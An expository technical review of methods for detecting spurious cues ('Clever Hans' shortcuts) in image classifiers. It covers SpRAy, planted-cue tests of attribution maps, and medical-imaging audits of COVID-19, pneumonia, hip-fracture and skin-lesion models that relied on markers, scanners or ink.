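*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the edge patterns in several areas of a picture and combines the summaries with fixed weights. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the older design.

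Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to draw maps for both classifiers. The network's maps marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing. The test pictures had the tags too, so accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse. The researchers had used the map to find the tag, but several versions of LRP fail the weight test, so it matters that the edits showed the classifier relied on the tag.

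### Sorting maps into groups

Someone still had to look at a map of an image that contained the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that a model that relies on a cue can still produce valid-looking maps for many images because those images don't contain it. If one film in a hundred carries a tag, a reviewer needs about 300 randomly chosen maps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one tagged film, and then has to notice the tag.

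Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which takes one class at a time and sorts a large set of maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each group.

1. Compute the LRP map of every image in the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores inside each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
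3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Set $w_{ij}=1$ if map $i$ and map $j$ have a link and $w_{ij}=0$ if they don't.
4. Put these numbers in a matrix $W$, put the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$, and compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$.
5. Use the eigenvalues to estimate how many groups there are, assign each map to a group with a standard clustering method, and look at examples from each group.

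The eigenvalues are useful because the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are four maps, of which the first two mark the tag and the last two mark the horse, with one link inside each pair:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second and third maps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The jump from 0.10 to 2, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$ so that classes of different sizes are comparable.

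SpRAy sorted the older classifier's horse maps into four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other equipment from riding events. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find a cue they had missed when inspecting maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the software had filled the margins of non-square pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. When they changed how the software filled the margins, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

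These discoveries were real but depended on favourable conditions. The inspected images contained the cue because they came from the same collection as the training images. A reviewer who runs SpRAy only on the hospital's own films could miss a tag that appears only on films from the vendor's other sites. The tags also appeared in regular places. SpRAy put tags in upright and wide pictures into different groups, presumably because it compares maps cell by cell, and a tag whose position varied from picture to picture might form no group at all. Finally, a person has to decide which groups are a problem. Hurdles, like tags, are not part of a horse, so a person has to judge whether the model should rely on them. Similarly, a radiologist might have to judge whether a group of maps that mark a chest tube reflects a legitimate sign.

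Delzer and Bender describe grouping maps computed at a deeper layer of the network, instead of maps of pixels, as a partial remedy for cues that overlap the object. They also show SpRAy working on a simple case. When they coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red, the maps of the zeros separated into two groups, one for colour and one for shape. But when they used SpRAy to label images for methods that repair biased models, it worked poorly on complex features and on datasets in which very few images broke the link between cue and label. Such datasets are common in medicine, where nearly all the positive films may come from one hospital.

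### Planting cues to count the misses

Published discoveries can't show how often maps miss a cue, because they include only the cues that someone found. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves.

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a cue to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the images of children before puberty. They trained five networks for each condition and reported averages.

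A network trained on tagged images need not rely on the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues checked with a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network gives to an image without the cue, $x^{+c}$ the same image with cue $c$ added, and $j$ the class that the cue accompanied in training:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[\,f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

This score is the probability that adding the cue moves an image into the cue's class. For example, if a network places 150 untagged hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class, and pasting the tag onto them moves 135 into that class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The wide gap between the thresholds keeps doubtful cases out of the comparison.

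The spurious score is an editing test that changes one feature of an image and measures the change in the output. Because it doesn't use an explanation, it can serve as the standard for judging explanations. But it requires the tester to know the cue beforehand.

### Three measures and the hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps from the two kinds of network. Here $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ are the maps of a spurious and a normal network, $x$ is an image without the cue, $x^{+c}$ is one with it, and $g$ is an ideal map that highlights only the cue. $S$ is the similarity index SSIM.

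$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known cue (K-SSD)} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x^{+c}),\; g\big)\\
\text{unknown cue (CCM)} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x),\; E_{\text{norm}}(x)\big)\\
\text{false alarm (FAM)} &= S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x^{+c}),\; E_{\text{spu}}(x^{+c})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The known-cue measure should be high, because a spurious network's map of a tagged X-ray ought to highlight the tag. The unknown-cue measure covers the case where a reviewer has only untagged X-rays. If it is high, the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's and give the reviewer no reason to worry. The false-alarm measure should be low, because a network that doesn't rely on the tag ought to produce a different map of a tagged X-ray from one that does. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's map directly with $g$.

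For the tag on the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. All four methods did reasonably well when the tag was in the picture. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization tests, scored best. But it also scored highest on both false-alarm measures, so its maps highlighted the tag strongly whether or not the network relied on it.

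The unknown-cue figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but 0.35 to 0.39 counts as weak similarity on their scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ for three of the methods. That difference is of little use to the hospital reviewer, who has no matching normal network to compare with the vendor's. A different pattern of speckle over the bones also wouldn't lead the reviewer to suspect a tag in the corner. To interpret 0.37 properly, one would want to know how similar the maps are for two normal networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

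On hand X-rays with a blurred background, the known-cue measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. Even a reviewer who knew about the blur and looked for it in the maps would have found little sign of it.

Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the spurious cues as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

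The other kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image was tagged, the ranking for a spurious network put more tagged images near the top. The user still had to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top images had in common. A common measure of a ranking's quality is the share of top images from the same class as the test image, and this share even rose when the network was spurious.

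### Why an absent tag leaves no mark, and an ignored one may

A small made-up model shows why maps of untagged images look normal. Let $b$ be the strength of the relevant signs in the bones and let $t$ be 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not:

$$S(b,t) = b + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$$

On an untagged X-ray the score is $b$. The gradient with respect to $t$ is zero because the tag detector is off, and integrated gradients also assigns zero to the tag if the baseline has none, so the map highlights only the bones. On a tagged X-ray the score rises by 2.5 and the gradient with respect to $t$ is 5, so the map highlights the tag. Both maps are faithful, but no number of maps of untagged X-rays would show what the model does with a tag.

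The tag in the experiment marked only one of five classes, so the networks also needed to learn about bones to tell the other four apart. A real detector trained on a mixture of tagged and untagged films could likewise learn both the disease and the tag, and use whichever was available.

One possible cause of the false alarms is that a hospital tag is bright and has sharp edges, so guided backpropagation and integrated gradients can both mark it even if the network barely uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also cite Shah and colleagues, who found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks don't reliably indicate which features the networks use.

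Part of the highlighting may even be correct. A network counts as normal if adding the tag rarely changes its predicted class, but the tag could still shift the class scores a little. The map doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to matter. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). A reviewer who rejected every network with a highlighted tag would therefore reject some normal ones.

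When a reviewer already suspects a particular cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the cue, for the class it is supposed to favour. If a tag makes the detector more likely to output "healthy", maps drawn only for "pneumonia" could miss it.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

People might notice things that a similarity index doesn't capture, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants. Each acted as a tester of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Randomly chosen participants received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions.

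The median ratings were as follows. An asterisk marks a result that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

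Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model, though the explanations lowered its median rating from 4 in the control condition to 3, the middle of the scale. People shown SmoothGrad rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those shown influential images gave both models a 3, which suggests general caution more than detection. With a warning, only the TCAV group rated the spurious model below the middle. The SmoothGrad group stayed at 3 even though its members knew what sort of problem to look for.

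An auditor would probably want a firmer result than "undecided" before blocking a product, and a hurried one might treat a 3 as approval. But the participants were not typical auditors. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The task also involved dogs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a radiologist would react to a map of a chest X-ray. Separate trials with clinicians address that question.

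### A trained detector in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged that conclusion in a reply later that year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that some explanations do contain information about unknown cues, even if people can't see it.

They first criticized the three measures. They compared artificial maps that highlighted exactly the right area with maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990 on the known-cue, unknown-cue and false-alarm measures, while the noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996. The measures barely separated a perfect method from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero for random images, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. Whatever the reason, a similarity score means little without a score for noise from the same software.

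Cardozo and colleagues replaced the person with a second neural network, a detector that looks at an explanation and decides whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. If $D$ is the detector, $f$ a model that it has not seen before and $y_f$ the correct answer for that model, the Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{EDS} = \Pr\big[\,D(E_f(x)) = y_f\,\big]$$

The noise maps scored 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The same scale applies to every kind of explanation, so heat maps can be compared directly with influential images.

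Cardozo and colleagues used images from two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models, then used the explanations of 70 models of each kind to train the detector and those of the other 30 to test it. With integrated gradients, the detector's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection and at least 0.98 on the other.

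On the second collection, the detector was still at least 98 per cent accurate on images that should have been uninformative, because they had no cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps for these images that a person could have used. Learning the cue had apparently changed how the models processed unrelated shapes, and the maps reflected the change. On the first collection, accuracy for the same kind of image was only 59 to 69 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

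This answers the claim that maps contain no information about an unknown cue, but it does not give the hospital reviewer a way to find one. The reviewer would need the vendor's training images and network design, and would have to train many pneumonia models with the cue and many without it. Most importantly, the reviewer would have to choose the cue, because Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each detector on models with the same one. Their cue is unknown only in the sense that the detector doesn't need to see it in the image. A reviewer who can already name a tag could paste it onto a few hundred films and calculate the spurious score in far less time.

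### Automated searches since 2025

More recent methods try to list possible spurious cues automatically. An early attempt, ACE, cut images into segments and treated groups of similar segments as candidate concepts, so it could propose only cues that the segmentation had isolated. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their own images, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

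*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that removes one image patch, or token, at a time, finds the patches that most affect the output, and checks whether they lie on the object of interest. In large experiments on ImageNet, networks with the same architecture differed greatly in how much they relied on spurious cues, depending on their training. The check needs the object's location, which for a chest X-ray means an outline of the diseased area. It can't flag a cue that lies on top of that area, and it may flag surroundings that a doctor would consider relevant.

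Other researchers identify the features a network has learned and trace the circuit through which they combine into a prediction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this on seven ImageNet classes in which earlier work had reported spurious cues, such as graffiti for "freight car". For each class, the researchers took one image that contained the cue, read through its circuit and found the responsible feature. Switching that feature off made the network less dependent on the cue, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that circuits contain known cues, but the researchers knew which cue to expect in each image.

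*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) goes further by removing the human inspection. It builds a single circuit for the whole network and searches it for features that the network relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased setting. Its examples for a standard vision transformer are "freight car" and "hummingbird", and at least one of these classes already had a documented cue. The definition also requires a standard for what normally accompanies a class. This is fairly easy to set for everyday objects such as freight cars, but for pneumonia it would take medical knowledge to decide whether a chest tube or a portable scanner belongs with the disease.

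Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tackle a situation between a known and an unknown cue. The auditor suspects an attribute, such as the patient's sex or the hospital, but doesn't know which parts of the image reveal it. They compare maps from three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and one trained for the same task on balanced data. They divide each map into a grid and rank the cells by importance, giving lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ respectively. Then they remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear function of $w$ can predict, and correlate what is left:

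$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(u - \hat u(w),\; v - \hat v(w)\big)$$

A high $\rho$ means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasize the same places, beyond what the task alone would explain. The cells that contribute most to $\rho$ form a map of the suspected cue. The method then groups these maps across images, much as SpRAy does.

In one test, Achara and colleagues used networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the biased training set, 4,500 of the 5,000 patients with fluid were women and 4,500 of the 5,000 without it were men. The resulting networks had accuracy gaps of 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst subgroups, compared with 10 to 12 for networks trained on balanced data. The cue maps concentrated on the breast shadow and the area below the lungs. Across the datasets, the researchers could also use the groups to select a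 fifth of the images that contained far more than a fifth of the errors, which would help a reviewer decide which images to check first.

Their masking experiments were less conclusive. Covering the regions tied to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random regions. Covering the suspected cue had a weaker effect, and it narrowed the gap between subgroups in some cases and widened it in others. The maps of the cue therefore show regions to test further. The method also needs attribute labels and enough balanced data to train two more networks. A hospital might have these for sex but not for every scanner setting.

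None of these methods deals with an image that lacks the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) addresses this case by starting from a misclassified image. The researchers added a patch to training images of sheep, then examined a test image that had no patch but that the network had misclassified. Grad-CAM could not show the patch because it wasn't there. They searched for the training images whose gradients most resembled that of the test image. The most influential ones showed sheep with the patch, and maps of those images highlighted the patch more than the animal. Adebayo and colleagues had thought that a user of such rankings must start with a test image that contains the cue. The sheep example suggests that a misclassified image without the cue can sometimes be enough, although it involves only one artificial patch. To try this on the pneumonia detector, the reviewer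 would need some films it had misclassified and access to the vendor's training set.

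## Medical imaging: models that relied on markers, scanners and patient position

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined whether networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays recognize the disease. Unlike the hospital reviewer, they could inspect both the networks and the training films. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had published directions for building their models but not the trained models. The three researchers therefore built a representative network, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions. Their results apply to a common way of building COVID-19 detectors, not to a particular product.

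### Training films from separate sources

DeGrave and colleagues combined two public collections, as the developers whose work they were checking had done. The positive films came from GitHub-COVID, which held 408 X-rays of 262 patients from journal figures and websites. The negative films came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Because each collection supplied only one kind of film, any consistent difference between the collections also separated positive films from negative ones. For example, any film with an arrow added by a journal was positive.

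The network did well on new films from the same two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish films also did well on new Spanish films and poorly on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer spurious cues in the Spanish data, because one research team had published all the films and they came from a single region. But the negative films came from one hospital, the positive ones came from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

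DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop in performance at a new hospital. Simpler models did not generalize any better, so the network's complexity did not explain the drop. The labels could also have meant different things. Journals tend to publish films with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

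### Maps of the lungs, letters and corners

To look for specific cues, DeGrave and colleagues drew maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that uses many baselines instead of one:

$$a_i = \mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of COVID-negative training films. Each map therefore explains why a film scored differently from typical negative films.

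Some maps highlighted the lungs, and a vendor could have chosen those for the hospital reviewer's file. But the maps also often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side. Its style differed between the positive and negative collections. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. On one positive film the strongest highlighting was in the bottom corners, and on another only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues thought the highlighting probably reflected how the patient was positioned and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back.

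DeGrave and colleagues chose this family of methods partly because it mathematically guarantees that pixels with no effect on the output receive no importance. The guarantee is limited because few pixels in a deep network have no effect at all. A highlighted letter could still be too weak a cue to change a diagnosis.

### Generated films and swapped markers

The researchers next trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that translate between two collections. Generator $G$ redraws a negative film to resemble the positive ones, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Two more networks try to tell the redrawn films from real ones, which pushes the generators to reproduce whatever distinguishes the collections. A penalty discourages unnecessary changes, because a film that passes through both generators should come back the same:

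$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb E\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb E\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a negative film and $y$ a positive one.

To make a film look positive, the generator clouded both lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The generators also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the collections differ, but the classifier may not use those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the redrawn films to the classifier, and it reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The classifier must have relied on something the generators had changed, but because they had changed lungs, markings and borders together, the test could not show which.

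Swapping only the markers isolated one cue. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the laterality markers of a positive and a negative film and measured the change in the model's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so as a control they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of the $n$ random swaps had a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

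$$p\text{-value} = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

In the pair reported in detail, the marker from the positive film raised the negative film's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to move a film from a 0.1 per cent probability of COVID-19 to 99.9 per cent. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Four random patches raised the negative film's output more than the marker did (p = 5/1001), and none lowered the positive film's output more (p = 1/1001).

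They tested patient position in the same way. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge of positive films and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative film into its top corners raised the log odds of a positive prediction by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

The maps were useful in this audit because other tests came before and after them. The poor results in Spain had shown there was a problem, the maps pointed to letters and shoulders as possible causes, and the edits confirmed that both affected the output. With the maps alone, a reviewer could have been reassured by the highlighted lungs and dismissed a highlighted letter as a fault of the attribution method.

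### Cues that two hospitals share

The test in Spain could reveal that a model relied on a cue only if that cue stopped working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. Some differences in patient position also appeared in both datasets. A COVID-19 detector could use any of these cues at both sites.

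Suppose two hospitals X-ray most of their COVID-19 patients in bed, from the front, and most other patients standing, from the back. If 80 per cent of the positive films and 20 per cent of the negative films at each hospital are taken from the front, a model that recognizes only the direction of the beam will be right 80 per cent of the time at both hospitals. The external test will show no drop in accuracy, even though the model has learned nothing about lungs.

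DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since half of it disappeared on images from Spain and cues shared with the training data could explain part of the rest. They didn't measure that part, so "minority" is an inference. Still, a reviewer who sees good results from another hospital should ask how that hospital differs from the ones in the training data. If they all use portable scanners for their sickest patients, the reviewer can't rule out that the model recognizes the scanner.

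Developers can reduce the problem by collecting positive and negative films from the same hospitals. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 of the 26 hospital centres in a British database, leaving out Leeds. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive film higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On films from a hospital trust in Leeds, the models had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.78, about the same as on new films from the training hospitals. On films from Granada, Spain, the AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.71, although some of that drop may come from different labelling rules.

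Even in the Leeds results, the best model apparently confused COVID-19 with other lung infections. Its AUC was 0.78 for all patients but 0.88 for a subset without any other kind of pneumonia. A map that highlighted the infected lung would have looked right whether the patient had COVID-19 or another infection.

Harkness and colleagues also tried cropping the films to the lungs, a common way to remove letters and other cues in the margins. The gap between men and women remained. One model using the cropped films found 75 per cent of COVID-19 cases in men but 62 per cent of those in women.

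### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

An earlier study had found signs of the hospital across most of the film. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained detectors on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept films from Indiana for an external test. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai films but in only 1.2 per cent of the NIH films. As a result, 91 per cent of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Ranking films by hospital, without looking at them, would therefore give an AUC of

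$$\frac{1 + 0.91 - 0.20}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked films with pneumonia above films without it, was 0.931 on a mix of films from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Ranking the mixed films only by each hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognizing the hospital improves the ranking only when the test mixes films from both, so the combined figure made the network look better than it was at either hospital.

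The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They made maps of this network, not of the pneumonia detector. The strongest highlighting was in the corners, where technicians place a metal token. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. Covering the token would have left many other clues, perhaps from image processing or compression. The maps showed that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but they did not show whether the pneumonia detector used it.

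Zech and colleagues supplied that evidence by experimenting with the training data. They put together five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, new films from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
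|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on films from the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. An auditor who chose the model with the best internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. An external test this small could easily miss a moderate drop in performance.

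Training at a single hospital would not have solved the problem. Another network correctly sorted all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency department films, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. Zech and colleagues found the reason only when they looked through the films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films had inverted colours and distinctive text.

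Scanner differences can also reduce performance when they don't act as a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol had an AUC that was 0.05 lower on average when tested on another. This drop may have occurred only because the new images differed from the training images, so it is weaker evidence of a spurious cue than the experiment with pneumonia rates.

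### Hip fractures and matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found several cues without using an attribution map. They used 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, their networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Hospital records, such as the scanner used and the urgency of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, so a network that could infer these details from an X-ray could use them to predict fractures indirectly.

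To prevent this, Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 test films that showed a fracture with a film of a similar patient who had none. They then matched the films in each pair on more and more characteristics. A network that detects the fracture itself should still tell the films apart.

| How the comparison films were chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
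| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, urgency and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the network did no better than guessing. Matching by age and sex alone, which an auditor might consider thorough, had revealed almost nothing.

A hip-fracture detector by Gale and colleagues passed the matching test when Badgeley and colleagues applied it, with an AUC that stayed at 0.99. Gale's model was trained on more X-rays and more fractures, and it used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint. Badgeley and colleagues had trained their own model on only 572 X-rays with fractures and shrunk each image to 299 pixels across, which may have erased fine fracture lines and left mainly indirect cues. But the result for Gale's model is less conclusive than it looks, because its dataset recorded fewer variables to match.

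A saliency map might not have revealed that the model relied on the scanner, because the scanner affects the look of the whole film, including the hip. Matching works wherever the cue is in the image, but it can control only for recorded variables.

The hidden cues can also mislead a doctor who uses the score. If the score already reflects a patient's fall, a doctor who knows about the fall may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

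### Surgical ink and rulers on skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) is the case closest to a real approval decision, because it tested a melanoma detector that already had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 skin lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink. The detector raised false alarms for 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it.

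The researchers also drew plain gradient maps, which linked the ink to the false alarms. The paired photographs are stronger evidence because they show how much the ink changed the diagnoses. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs to the lesion, false alarms fell to 3, fewer than in the photographs without ink. Cropping must therefore have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing other surroundings or making the lesion larger in the frame. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common in the melanoma training images but did not establish this.

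Rulers are also common in skin photographs. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) used images of the unmarked lesions with rulers pasted on electronically to test methods that reduce a model's reliance on such objects.

*CAMEO* (2026) describes a system that uses attribution maps to outline skin lesions automatically. In HAM10000, a public collection of skin images, the maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. The developers removed this highlighting by setting the map to zero where the top 30 per cent and right 40 per cent of the image overlap, which is 12 per cent of its area. They attribute the highlighting to the method's strong response to sharp edges. But they also cite Bissoto and colleagues, who found that skin classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion had been removed, so the classifier may have been using the ruler.

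Blanking the corner of the map can improve an outline of the lesion, but it doesn't change what the classifier relies on. An auditor who saw only the masked map would have no reason to suspect that the classifier was using the ruler. The vendor should disclose any masking and supply the unmasked maps.

### How well maps locate disease

Hospitals may also judge a map by whether it marks the diseased area. In 2022, Stanford researchers tested how well maps do this, using 668 chest X-rays of 500 patients from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to create a reference. Three others then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared these outlines with maps from seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP, and later released a set of expert outlines as CheXlocalize.

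They used two measures. The hit rate is the share of films on which the map's brightest point, or the point that a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the whole highlighted area $A$ with the reference area $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

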